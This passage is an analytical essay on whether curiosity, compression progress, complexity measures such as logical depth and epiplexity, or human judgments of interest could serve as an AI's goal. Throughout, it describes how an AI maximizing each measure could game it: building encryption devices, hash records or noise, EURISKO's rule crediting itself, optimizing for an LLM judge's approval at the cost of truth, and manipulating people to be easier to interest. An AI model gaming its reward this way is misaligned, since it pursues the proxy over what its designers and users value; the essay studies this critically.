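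Ent(*w*) − Ent(*w* | *e*).

Here *w* stands for the agent's probabilities for its hypotheses before the observation, and *w* | *e* for its probabilities afterwards. Ent is their entropy, which here measures the agent's remaining uncertainty in bits.

Suppose the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides, so it has one bit of uncertainty. If the coin lands tails, the agent learns that the coin is fair and earns that bit. Later tosses earn nothing, even though the agent still can't predict how they will land. Orseau and colleagues state that KL-KSA "does not consider noise to be information", and that it behaved as expected in various toy experiments.

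An earlier design, Shannon-KSA, gets larger rewards for observations it considered less likely, so a source of white noise can hold its attention forever. This design has more in common with Schmidhuber's 1990 reward for prediction errors than with his reward for compression progress, although *AIXIjs* describes it as closely related to the reward for compression progress.

KL-KSA would gain much less from the encryption device than an agent that seeks compression progress would. If its hypotheses treat the key as a random draw, the agent learns nothing about how the device works from seeing the key, and it earns no reward. If they treat the key as a fixed but unknown property of the device, the agent can earn up to 256 bits by identifying the key among 2^256 possibilities. The gigabyte of output adds nothing to that. The agent's expected lifetime reward is also limited, because on average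 it can't remove more uncertainty than it started with. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that finite initial uncertainty is enough to keep the total reward finite.

This protection requires hypotheses that involve chance. The same work points out that if every hypothesis is deterministic, seeking information is identical to seeking surprise. Each hypothesis then fixes every coin toss in advance, so a toss rules out about half of them and counts as a full bit of knowledge. Pseudorandom streams pose a problem because they really are deterministic, yet an agent with limited computing power would do best to treat them as chance.

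Limited computing power also undermines the guarantee. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study agents that consider every hypothesis a computer could simulate. They prove that a program can get arbitrarily close to the best knowledge-seeking behaviour, but only in the limit. The program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles near the right one, but nobody can tell when it has run long enough. A usable AI would need a cruder approximation, and the proofs about noise do not automatically apply to it.

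Such an approximation's response to the device depends on how it measures knowledge. If it keeps an explicit list of hypotheses about how things work, a key should still be worth no more than 256 bits. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention that researchers also measure information gain by how much an observation changes a model's predictions of existing data. The key would change eight billion of those predictions from even odds to certainty, so the reward would again be about eight billion bits. An AI with limited computing power can therefore still resist worthless puzzles, but only if its designer avoids this second measure, which is one of the more convenient ones.

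Even the ideal agent can gain reward from trivia. Suppose the basic laws of physics take 100,000 bits to state. Locating one grain of sand to the nearest millimetre on a beach a hundred metres long and ten metres wide takes about 30 bits. If the agent's hypotheses describe the world completely, finding about 3,300 grains of sand, less than a teaspoonful, is worth as much to it as discovering all of physics. A designer could reward only the discovery of general laws, provided someone could distinguish a world's laws from its particular arrangement. But once an AI with that goal had discovered all the laws, it would have nothing more to gain from the universe.

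## Whether measures of structure exclude empty computation

An AI that valued organized complexity would care about what exists rather than what it had just learned, so it would gain nothing by hiding a key from itself. It could still fill the universe with worthless things if they scored high on its measure of complexity. A useful test of any such measure is to look for the thing that scores highest for the resources it takes to make, because an AI maximizing the measure would make as much of that thing as it could.

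The easiest way to get high Kolmogorov complexity is to generate noise. The output of an inexpensive circuit that amplifies thermal noise will almost always score close to the maximum. If developers estimated complexity by the size of a compressed file, the AI wouldn't need a source of randomness, because the output of a pseudorandom generator doesn't compress either. Physical entropy is just as easy to raise, for instance by burning down a library.

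Nobody in this dispute argues that noise is valuable. Physicists and computer scientists have proposed several measures that are low for both noise and simple repetition. The same test applies to these measures.

### Cream in coffee

In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) consider cream mixing into coffee. The cup is easy to describe when the cream lies on top and when the two liquids have mixed completely, but the tendrils in between take a longer description. Entropy rises throughout, so it cannot account for this rise and fall in complexity.

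They simulated the cup as a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In one version, each step swaps a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring cream and coffee particles. In the other, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and cream particles can share cells without limit. To estimate entropy, they compressed the whole grid with an ordinary file compressor. To estimate what they call apparent complexity, they first blurred the grid by replacing each cell with the average of the square around it. They then sorted the averages into three shades (mostly coffee, mixed, mostly cream) and compressed the result. Blurring removes fine-grained noise, so only larger features count.

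Apparent complexity rose and then fell in both versions, but part of the rise was an artefact. Where the blurred picture faded smoothly from cream to coffee, one row of cells lay on the border between two shades, and small random fluctuations switched its cells between them. The compressed file had to encode these random changes, so they counted as structure. Aaronson and colleagues therefore used seven shades instead of three, and changed any cell within one shade of its row's most common shade to that shade. After this correction, the peak remained in the version where particles blocked one another but largely disappeared in the version where they moved independently.

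A proof supports the correction. When the particles move independently, the expected amount of cream depends only on the row and the time elapsed. If the blurring squares are large enough, the blurred picture is almost certain to stay within one shade of this expectation. After the correction, a program can therefore reproduce the picture from the grid's side length *n* and the number of steps *t*, which take only about log₂ *n* + log₂ *t* bits to specify. Nobody has proved that the other version becomes complex, and compressed file sizes can't prove it because they give only an upper limit on complexity.

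Apparent complexity thus ranks the three stages of mixing as most people would, but an AI that maximized it would produce coarse random noise rather than patterns like those in coffee. Suppose the grid has 1,000 cells on each side and the blurring squares are ten cells wide. Blurring averages noise in single cells into a nearly uniform mixture. But if the AI divides the grid into 10,000 tiles, each ten cells wide, and gives each tile one of the three shades at random, blurring leaves the centres of the tiles unchanged. The picture then has about 16,000 bits of apparent complexity, all from the random choice of shades.

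In the simulations, the coffee's highest score grew in proportion to the grid's side length. The random tiles' score grows with the grid's area, so on a large enough grid the tiles score much higher. A different blurring function would only change the size of the tiles. Aaronson and colleagues recognize that someone has to choose this function and that their choice relies on human perception, but they argue that physics makes it natural to average over nearby points.

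Light-cone complexity, which Shalizi and colleagues proposed in 2004, measures how many bits the past of a point in a system contains about that point's future. Constantly changing noise scores low because its past doesn't help predict its future. However, Aaronson and colleagues point out that a fully mixed cup of coffee and cream in which only one particle moves at each step would score high, because its random arrangement hardly changes. By the same reasoning, an AI could get a high score by writing random bits to a disk and leaving them there.

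### A record of a billion hashes

Logical depth, roughly the computing time an object's near-shortest programs need, excludes both kinds of noise. Random tiles and a disk of random bits are shallow because their shortest programs only copy out the bits. In *Measuring Complexity* (1994), Nick Szabo compared a hot gas with a condor's DNA. Both take many bits to describe, but the gas is shallow, and he concluded that depth comes closer to measuring value. He also asked whether complexity is valuable or costly, and depth might measure only how much computing an object takes, not how valuable it is.

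A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string, usually 256 bits, that looks random and changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. Suppose a computer hashes the number zero, hashes the result, and continues for a billion hashes, recording every millionth value. A processor can finish this within minutes. The record contains 1,000 values, or 256,000 bits, which look like noise and have no use.

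A program of perhaps 10,000 bits can reproduce the record, because it only has to contain the hash function, the starting number and the number of rounds. But it has to carry out all billion hashes, which takes trillions of elementary steps, because nobody knows a way to skip ahead in such a chain. A program that stores the values and prints them takes almost no time, but it is about 246,000 bits longer than necessary, and Bennett's definition excludes any program that could be much shorter.

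A compromise between the two programs, which computes the first 500 values and stores the last 500, would halve the running time but be 128,000 bits longer than it needs to be. Even with a tolerance of 100 bits, a program could not store a single value instead of computing it, since each value takes 256 bits. The record is therefore very deep if no shortcut exists.

A single value would not be deep, however long the computer had run. The shortest program that produces it just stores the 256 bits and prints them, which is quick, while a program that contains the hash function is far longer. Someone who finds one such value has no evidence that it came from a long computation rather than 256 coin flips. The hashing program becomes shorter only when there are about forty values to print.

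Bennett himself argues in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* that if cryptographically strong pseudorandom functions exist, a process can produce deep objects efficiently, using little memory compared with their depth. The hash record also depends on the fact that a small object, like a microscopic fossil, can be evidence of a very long history. If the computer runs for a year and records 1,000 evenly spaced values, the record will be as short as before but over a hundred thousand times as deep.

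Nobody can calculate the depth of a forest, and it may exceed that of any hash record people could make today. But a forest spends most of its energy on processes that leave no lasting trace, such as the random motion of molecules in a leaf. An AI that maximized depth would do better with machines that compute as much as possible and preserve evidence of the computation. It could give each machine a different starting number so that none repeated another's work. The best arrangement of matter for this purpose is very unlikely to contain forests.

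Depth also undervalues some patterns that most people would call complex. Aaronson and colleagues point out that a short, fast program can produce such patterns, including the tendrils in their coffee example. An AI that maximized depth would rank these patterns below an unreadable list of numbers that took longer to compute.

### The Bitcoin blockchain

The Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of all payments in that currency, is a real object that resembles the hash record. Vidal and Delahaye cite it in *Universal Ethics* as a practical link between logical depth and intrinsic value. They say the blockchain's high computational content makes it nearly impossible to falsify.

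Computers called miners add payments to the record in blocks. A miner has to find a number that, when hashed with the rest of the block's summary, gives a result below a set limit. The only known method is to try one number after another. In late 2025, about one attempt in 2^79 (roughly 6 × 10^23) succeeded. Anyone can check a successful number almost instantly.

A program that stores a blockchain's successful numbers can print the whole record quickly, but it is longer than it needs to be, so it does not show that the blockchain is shallow. Suppose the miner had to find a number of 100 bits. A shorter program could store only the first 21 bits and try all 2^79 endings, of which on average only one would work. This saves nearly 79 bits per block, but the program must repeat the miner's search.

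A single recent block is deep at a tolerance of twenty bits, but at 100 bits it takes two blocks together. The whole chain has more than 900,000 blocks. Although the early ones took far fewer attempts, a program that stored all the successful numbers would still be tens of millions of bits longer than necessary. So Vidal and Delahaye are right that the blockchain is deep in Bennett's sense, provided nobody finds a faster way to mine.

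Depth and resistance to forgery are different properties. A digital signature is practically impossible to forge without the signer's secret key, but it is shallow because a short program containing the key can produce it in a fraction of a second. The blockchain is both deep and hard to forge because its designer made forgery require a large amount of repeated computation.

The example supports their view only if people value the blockchain for its depth, and the evidence suggests that they don't. In September 2022 Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency, replaced mining with a system in which participants deposit coins to guarantee their honesty. This cut its electricity use by more than 99 percent. New blocks no longer contained evidence of long searches, but people kept using the currency.

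Vidal and Delahaye could reply that mining is valuable in the same way as the lock on a library door, because it protects other complex things. This reasonably explains why Bitcoin's users want mining, but it makes mining valuable as a means. The hash record contains the same kind of computation but protects nothing, and nobody would pay for it.

### Counting only the regularities

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd tried to separate what is regular in an object from what is accidental. A set of strings with a probability for each is called an ensemble, and an ensemble can serve as a theory of an object that is a typical member of it. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, express Gell-Mann and Lloyd's total information as

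Σ(*E*) = *K*(*E*) + *H*(*E*).

Here *K*(*E*) is the length of the shortest description of the ensemble, and *H*(*E*) is its entropy, roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify one member. The effective complexity of *x* is the smallest *K*(*E*) among ensembles in which *x* is typical and whose total information is close to *K*(*x*). It excludes *H*(*E*), so the random details of *x* don't add to its effective complexity.

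A million coin flips have very low effective complexity, because the ensemble of all million-bit strings takes only a few bits to describe. The hash record also scores low, because it is the only member of an ensemble that takes 10,000 bits to describe. Effective complexity therefore avoids the main counterexample to depth. *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) explains that effective complexity should be high for things that combine deterministic processes with many historical accidents, as living things do.

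Unfortunately, the definition also makes living things simple. Imagine a wallpaper with a motif of a million coin flips, printed a thousand times. One theory specifies the exact motif, which takes a million bits and leaves no entropy. Another specifies only that some million-bit motif repeats a thousand times, which takes perhaps 100 bits and leaves a million bits of entropy. Both have about the same total information, so the definition uses the shorter theory, and the wallpaper scores about 100 bits. A similar theory could treat everything distinctive about tigers as one possible outcome of chance and evolution.

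Gell-Mann and Lloyd knew about this problem. *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2010) quotes their warning that without further conditions, "every entity would come out simple!" They therefore allow extra conditions on the ensemble, which could require it to include the features of tigers that an observer considers regular. *Measuring complexity* (2019) notes that this makes the measure subjective, because the observer decides what counts as a regularity. If a sequence counts as a regularity whenever it recurs in many copies, as a tiger's genes do, then the random motif counts too. An AI could then reach any score by generating random sequences and making many copies of them.

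Sophistication, which the computer scientist Moshe Koppel developed, attempts the same separation without an observer. Koppel, in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, describes it as a measure of the planning that went into an object, whereas depth measures how much the object has evolved. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues give, it is

soph_*c*(*x*) = the smallest *K*(*S*) of any set *S* that contains *x* and satisfies *K*(*S*) + log₂|*S*| ≤ *K*(*x*) + *c*.

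The set contains |*S*| strings, so picking out *x* once the set is known takes log₂|*S*| bits, and *c* is a small tolerance. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and someone records a million tosses, 900,000 of them heads. Describing the set of all such sequences takes perhaps 100 bits, and picking one of them takes about 469,000 more, so the sophistication of the record is at most about 100 bits.

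Aaronson and colleagues show that a short program that uses randomness will almost never produce a sophisticated output. This is because the output is almost always typical of the set of outputs that were about equally likely, and that set is easy to describe. If the universe began in a simple state and follows simple laws that involve chance, its forests and libraries are products of such a program, so they are probably not sophisticated. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but the only known way to construct them is through an exotic mathematical argument.

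*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) helps explain why they are so rare. It proves that sophistication nearly equals a form of depth based on the busy beaver function, the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it halts. This function grows faster than any function a program could calculate. A computation of 10^120 steps would have a depth of only a few hundred bits on this measure, because a program of that length can count to 10^120 and stop. *Defining Pathway Assembly and Exploring its Applications* (2018) quotes a similar result, that a string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must have "astronomically large depth".

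Sophistication therefore excludes empty computation, but only because it is low for nearly everything anyone could make, so it also gives an AI no reason to prefer an intact library to a burned one.

### Structure that a limited observer can find

Aaronson and colleagues suggested that limiting the available computation might rescue sophistication. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, develop a measure that does this, though their purpose is to choose good training data for AI systems. They consider every program that assigns probabilities to the possible data and runs within a time limit *T*. For random data *X*, they pick the program *P* that minimizes

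|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term is the program's length, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's probabilities. Epiplexity is the length of the program that minimizes their sum, which is roughly the size of the best theory that an observer with limited time could use. Time-bounded entropy is the second term for that program, and it measures what still looks random to that observer.

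Noise has almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program assigns the same probability to every string. Finzi and colleagues prove that the same holds for pseudorandom data if the key is secret and the observer can't break the generator. The hash record also has little epiplexity. An observer with enough time to compute a billion hashes needs only the 10,000-bit program, and to an observer with less time the record looks like noise. Encrypted puzzles would add little to an AI's score, because the cipher's program would count only once, however many keys the AI revealed.

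Epiplexity also seems to measure something useful to a learner. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, giving some the moves first and others the final position first. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict but raised their epiplexity, and the resulting models were better at judging which side was ahead. In another comparison, web text had more epiplexity than chess games, which had more than small photographs. More than 99 percent of the information in the photographs was random, and most of that was unpredictable detail in individual pixels.

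But very simple machinery can also produce high epiplexity. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours'. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on random starting rows to predict the colours of 64 cells 48 steps later. Rule 15 produced simple patterns with little epiplexity, and rule 30 produced apparent noise with none. Rule 54 produced a mixture of order and disorder, and the models kept learning more of its structure as they trained.

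Rule 54 scores high because an observer who can't simulate every step has to learn how larger patterns move and collide. An AI that maximized epiplexity could fill computers with such automata, whether or not anyone looked at them. It could also make puzzles by hiding part of the input. When Finzi and colleagues hid some starting cells under rule 30, a model had to work out the possible values of those cells, and epiplexity rose with the number hidden. Each additional hidden cell roughly doubled the computation needed. Finzi and colleagues suspect that the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length by an unlimited amount.

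The proven result is much weaker. If certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold, there are data whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length, which is slow growth. The larger values come from experiments with neural networks. A quick way to estimate epiplexity is to take the number of bits needed to predict each piece of training data when it first arrived, subtract the number needed after training, and add up the differences. This sum is nearly the same as Schmidhuber's lifetime total of compression progress, except that he also subtracts the length of the final compressor.

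An AI could score well on this estimate with data that have little epiplexity as it is defined. Suppose a programmer fills a table with a million coin flips and records tens of millions of random look-ups from it. A short program can treat the first appearance of each entry as a coin flip and predict every later appearance, so the data contain little structure. A neural network would instead memorize the table during training. Its predictions would improve greatly, so the estimate would count up to a million bits of noise as structure.

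Epiplexity also depends on the observer. When Finzi and colleagues gave a model enough computing power to run rule 54 step by step, it apparently found the simple rule, and the measured epiplexity suddenly dropped. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, points out that giving a learner a simulator's code can also lower the epiplexity of the data the simulator generates. Both results make sense for a measure of what remains to be learned. But if epiplexity were intrinsic value, publishing source code could destroy most of a world's value without changing anything in that world. A designer could prevent this by fixing the observer's knowledge and time limit in advance, but would need a reason to choose one observer over another.

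Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures structural information "irrespective of its content", and that a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a given task. They don't claim that epiplexity measures moral value.

### Seven objects compared

The table applies four of these measures to seven objects. P marks proved entries, where the proof covers at least nearly all objects of that kind. C marks entries that depend on unproved assumptions about cryptography, and J marks judgments. Effective complexity without extra conditions behaves much like sophistication, so it has no separate column.

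| Object | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Sophistication | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank crystal | low (P) | low (P) | low (P) | low (P) |
| Noise | high (P) | low (P) | low (P) | low (P) |
| Digits of π | low (P) | probably low (J) | low (P) | low (P) |
| Hash record | low (P) | high (C) | low (P) | low (C) |
| Turbulent fluid | high (J) | low (J) | low (J) | low to moderate (J) |
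| Forest | high (J) | high (J) | low (J) | high (J) |
| Library | high (J) | high (J) | low (J) | high (J) |

The entry for the epiplexity of π assumes an observer with enough time to calculate the digits. The low depth of a turbulent fluid follows from Bennett's comparison of the sun with the earth. The sun has been active for billions of years, but its turbulence quickly erases evidence of events such as sunspots, while the earth's solid rock preserves traces of the past. A fluid may still have some epiplexity, because an observer who can't predict its exact motion can learn which motions are common.

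All the entries for the forest and the library, the objects most people would want an AI to preserve, are judgments. The forest's epiplexity is especially uncertain, because nobody has measured it and the photographs scored lowest in the experiment. Still, epiplexity is the only column in which noise and the hash record score low while the forest and the library score high. It comes closest to ordinary preferences on these seven objects, but rule 54 would also score high.

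### What a defender can do

A defender of organized complexity could accept that a hash record is as valuable as a library of equal depth. This view keeps the theory simple and requires no judgments about meaning or use. But it would oblige people to replace the library with hash machines if the machines produced more depth from the same materials. Vidal and Delahaye need not accept this conclusion, because they allow that other conceptions of complexity could support somewhat different ethical theories.

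A designer could also combine measures, for example by requiring both great depth and high epiplexity. The hash record would fail on epiplexity, but an AI could store it in the same file as the output of many rule 54 automata, and the file would score high on both measures. Requiring every part of the file to pass would only lead the AI to mix the two kinds of data more finely, unless the designer also specified how small a part could be. Each additional measure rules out some known counterexamples but adds weights and thresholds that the designer has to choose. If the designer keeps adjusting them until the scores agree with human preferences, those preferences mostly determine what scores high.

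A defender could also require complex things to have a function. Vidal and Delahaye already give function some importance, since they see little loss in giving up obsolete machines. Requiring a function would exclude an idle hash record, but also much that the theory was meant to protect. For example, an undiscovered fossil has no function, even if it is the only trace of an extinct species.

It is also easy to give such a computation a function. The cryptocurrency Solana uses a chain of hashes like the one described above as a clock, because anyone who sees the recorded values can tell that time must have passed between them. An AI could build billions of machines that used one another's hash records to keep time and did nothing else. Each record would have a function, but the system as a whole would have no purpose. To exclude such a system, the defender would have to require that the records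 be useful to someone who wants the result, and then complexity alone would no longer make them valuable.

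## Whether human judgments of interest can repair the criterion

Nobody is interested in an encrypted gigabyte of zeros or a record of a billion hashes, so a designer might reward an AI only for things that people find interesting. Whether this would work depends partly on what kind of property interestingness is. It seems to be a relation between a thing and a mind, unlike mass, which an instrument can measure without reference to anybody. The same crossword interests someone who hasn't solved it and bores someone who has. Anyone who makes interestingness a goal therefore has to say whose mind counts.

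Schmidhuber agrees that what is interesting depends on the observer, but in his theory the observer is the AI itself. The obvious repair is to make people the observers instead.

### Interesting to whom

Hughes and his co-authors at Google DeepMind define open-endedness, roughly the ability to keep producing new and interesting things, in terms of an observer. According to Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a system is open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to that observer. At time *t*, the observer uses everything the system has produced so far to predict what it will produce at a later time *T*. The expected error is E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)], where ℓ is the observer's loss function, a rule for scoring errors. The two conditions are:

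- Novelty: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Seeing more of the system's products makes each future one easier to predict.

A television that shows random noise stops being novel once the observer has learned the noise's statistics. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it isn't learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The encryption device is also unlearnable for the same reason. Unlike compression progress, this definition counts only predictions of future observations.

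Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would find nothing new in them, but an engineering student would find them novel and learnable. The judgment also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads ever more complex Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the early ones, and the later ones will then stop getting easier. A machine with a better memory might judge its own products open-ended long after people had lost track of them, so Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority where safety is concerned.

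Naming a human observer isn't enough, though. A machine with a hidden table of coin flips could print a list every day that repeats the previous day's list and adds one more flip. An observer can't predict 90 of the bits in day 100's list on day 10, but only 50 of them are still unknown on day 50. On any given day, lists further ahead are harder to predict, and each new list makes all the later ones easier to predict, so the machine meets both conditions if the observer's loss function counts every bit.

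Hughes and colleagues can exclude this machine only through the loss function. They hold that the interesting parts of a product are the features the observer decides are useful to learn, and a person who doesn't care about coin flips would give errors about them no weight. Their definition therefore presupposes a judgment of what is interesting.

### Weighted compression progress

Looks proposes to supply this judgment as a set of weights. His AI would multiply the bits it saves by the importance of the data, giving zero weight to pseudorandom sequences and positive weight to images of human faces and the knowledge in books. He thinks people already weight data this way, most clearly in their interest in faces and personal relationships, and he argues that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they come from bodily experience. He concedes that weighted compression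 progress is less elegant than the original principle, but thinks it may be more practical.

The weights would need to be very accurate. If reading a book yields a million bits of progress at full weight, and a round with the encryption device takes as long and yields eight billion, the AI will prefer the device unless the device's weight is below 1/8,000.

Weighting data by type also leaves a loophole. The device could use its secret key to choose the features of a thousand invented faces. An observer who is used to faces might need 10,000 bits to store each one, so revealing the key would save nearly ten million bits, and all the data would be images of faces. A similar device could write novels by letting the key choose among plausible next words. To exclude these products, the weights would have to reflect why people care about faces, which has a lot to do with the people they belong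 to. A list of data types can't express that, but a person could judge each case, and perhaps a model trained on human judgments could too.

### Programs that choose what is interesting

Early discovery programs relied on hand-written rules for what counts as interesting. Douglas Lenat's AM (1976) used them to guide its exploration of mathematics. According to *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025), the designers of AM and its successors wrote large sets of these rules, often hundreds. The rules led to early progress but were hard to extend to new fields.

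In Lenat's later program, EURISKO, each rule had a score for its worth. One rule reportedly got a very high score by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. The score was supposed to reflect what a rule had discovered, but it actually measured the discoveries credited to it.

More recent systems can learn their standard of interest. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a search for programs that score each new mathematical object in the context of the theory built so far. The search favours programs that lead to the most external reward in the long run, so somebody still has to choose that reward.

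*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the reasoning that people write a great deal about what interests and bores them. Its agents learn tasks in simulated worlds. A training program estimates learning progress from recent changes in the agent's success rate and favours the tasks where progress is fastest. But an agent can go on learning trivial variations forever, such as new ways to arrange the same silverware. The researchers therefore gave a language model a description of what the agent could already do and used it to predict which tasks people would find interesting next. If the model classified a task as boring, they multiplied its chance of selection by 0.001. This is close to Looks's proposal, except that it measures progress in success rates instead of bits.

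They tested the method in three worlds. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, they mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones (such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood) and 1,023 that were too hard. BabyAI is a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and AI2-THOR is a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned in ten runs.

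| How the tasks were chosen | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

Without the language model's judgments, the agent in Crafter spent much of its training on the boring variations. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the language model proposed new tasks that suited the agent's abilities, while the other two methods drew on random tasks that were usually too difficult. The difference in results may therefore have little to do with interest.

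In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model did almost as well as a filter that the researchers had given the right answers. But they had created Crafter's boring tasks themselves, in the main test just by changing a number, so the result shows that the model could recognize a kind of triviality they already had in mind. Their small multiplier also worked partly because a success rate can't change by more than 1. Compression progress has no such limit, so the same multiplier would be too weak to rule out the encryption device.

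In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) went further and had language models write the code for new tasks and their simulated worlds. A model judged whether each task was interesting when proposing it, and again when comparing it with similar earlier tasks. In one run, a simulated robot learned 16 tasks and failed to learn 6, and the second check rejected one more. When the researchers removed both judgments, the tasks became less varied.

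When Faldor and colleagues removed the judgments, the system also produced fewer tasks that were new, solvable and interesting. But a language model decided which tasks counted as interesting, so this measure partly compares the model's judgments with its own. Faldor and colleagues also asked 50 people whether the robot had completed its tasks, but not whether the tasks were interesting. Their answers matched the system's 72.7 percent of the time.

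### How closely models match people

Mishra and colleagues asked 63 people online to rate how interesting they found ten mathematics problems each, on a scale from 0 to 100. The problems came from a set of 18, mostly school competition problems and variants of them. The average ratings from each of twelve language models accounted for 48 to 78 percent of the variation in people's average ratings. The average ratings from one half of the participants accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did.

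The models' reasons matched people's less well. Forty-eight competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated how much factors such as an elegant statement made a problem interesting to them, and their answers covered the whole scale. Most models chose only one or two points on the scale for each factor, even when the researchers asked fifty times. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also rated interest almost exactly in line with difficulty, while the link was much weaker in people. An AI rewarded according to these models' ratings might raise its score just by making problems harder.

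Agreement was much worse on problems that language models had written. Thirty participants rated some of these problems, and even the model whose ratings best matched theirs accounted for only about 11 percent of the variation, a match that could have been due to chance. These samples are small, but the result matters because a judge that guides an AI would mostly rate things the AI had made.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) studied mathematicians' choices instead of their ratings. It examined which theorems in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, contributors marked as main results, put on lists of important theorems or called by a name. A formula based on features of each theorem and its proof ranked a chosen theorem above an unchosen one in 78 to 83 percent of pairs, which was better than any single feature did. A language model given only the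 theorems' statements did so in 76 to 81 percent of pairs. When it was also given the proofs, it did about as well as the formula on two of the three kinds of choice.

Judgments of interest were also largely shared. Gangloff fitted one common set of weights to the three kinds of choice, and it kept between 91 and 99 percent of the formula's predictive power. This is some evidence that interestingness depends on the theorem as well as on the person judging it. But the people judging were all mathematicians, and Gangloff cautions that agreement within one culture may reflect what its members have learned to value together.

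His formula favours theorems whose proofs draw on many fields and are long compared with the statement. It would still be a poor goal for an AI, which could satisfy it with worthless theorems. "The billionth value in this chain of hashes begins with a zero" is a short statement, and the only known way to prove or refute it is to compute all billion values. An AI could add breadth by combining several such computations from different fields. Mathematicians have no reason to put such theorems in a library, so fitting the formula to their choices would not stop it from rating these theorems highly.

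The evidence is mixed on how closely language models match experts' judgments of research ideas. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026), a model's novelty scores differed from individual experts' scores by 1.70 points on average, and the experts differed from one another by 1.73. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two experts agreed with each other 54 percent of the time about which of two research questions was less obvious, but with the models only 30 to 40 percent of the time. The models agreed among themselves 62 percent of the time, so consulting several may not reveal a shared error. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that small changes to a model judge's instructions affected its accuracy more for ideas written by language models than for ideas written by people.

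### Optimizing for the judge's approval

Zhang and colleagues expected any model of interest to become unreliable once a system optimized for its approval. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, measured something similar. They had language models propose hypotheses about how a neural network's design and settings affect its performance. They could check each hypothesis exactly because published tables already contained the results for all the networks involved.

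Yang and Shi then used Anthropic's Claude Opus to revise the procedure for generating hypotheses so that Opus itself would score the hypotheses higher for novelty and quality. The scores rose on both sets of tables and for all three models that generated hypotheses, but the share of hypotheses that were true fell by 46 to 68 percent. Yang and Shi had registered this test in advance, though it covered only one optimized procedure and measured truth rather than interest. Truth still matters here because a scientist has little use for a hypothesis that merely sounds novel.

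The search behind this result covered only three rounds of three candidate procedures. In another part of the study, the optimizer worked towards a score based on the tables themselves. One resulting procedure, which drafts 30 hypotheses and keeps 10, raised the share of true hypotheses from 79 to 83 percent with one model on one set of tables. More of its hypotheses were true than a panel of other models had predicted. This suggests that the main problem was the judge rather than optimization itself. Interest has no comparable table, because a judge of interest can only be checked against people's reactions.

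Zhang and colleagues suggest updating the judge with new human ratings whenever its judgments go wrong. This could work as long as people can keep up with what the AI produces. But if the AI's reward depends on what people will find interesting in future, the AI could also raise its reward by making people easier to interest. A designer could prevent this by fixing the standard in advance, as Hughes and colleagues require for their loss function so that an observer can't rig the result. But a standard fixed in 1900 would have excluded the twelve-tone music that some listeners later learned to enjoy.

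### What is left for progress to do

The weighted reward is compression progress multiplied by a weight for human interest. If the weights don't vary much, progress determines what the AI does, and it builds the encryption device. If they vary enough to outweigh any amount of progress, the AI in effect pursues whatever people value, and the designer needs the detailed account of human values that compression progress was supposed to make unnecessary.

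Weights based only on interest wouldn't provide that account. People read eagerly about murders and shipwrecks without wanting more of them to happen, so the weights would have to reflect what people want to exist as well as what holds their attention.

If the weights were perfect, including progress in the formula could even do harm, because anything that offers nothing more to learn, such as a favourite record or perhaps an evening with an old friend, would earn no reward however much people care about it. A designer who fully trusts the weights would therefore do better to drop progress from the formula. Without that trust, the designer can't rely on the weights to rule out the device.

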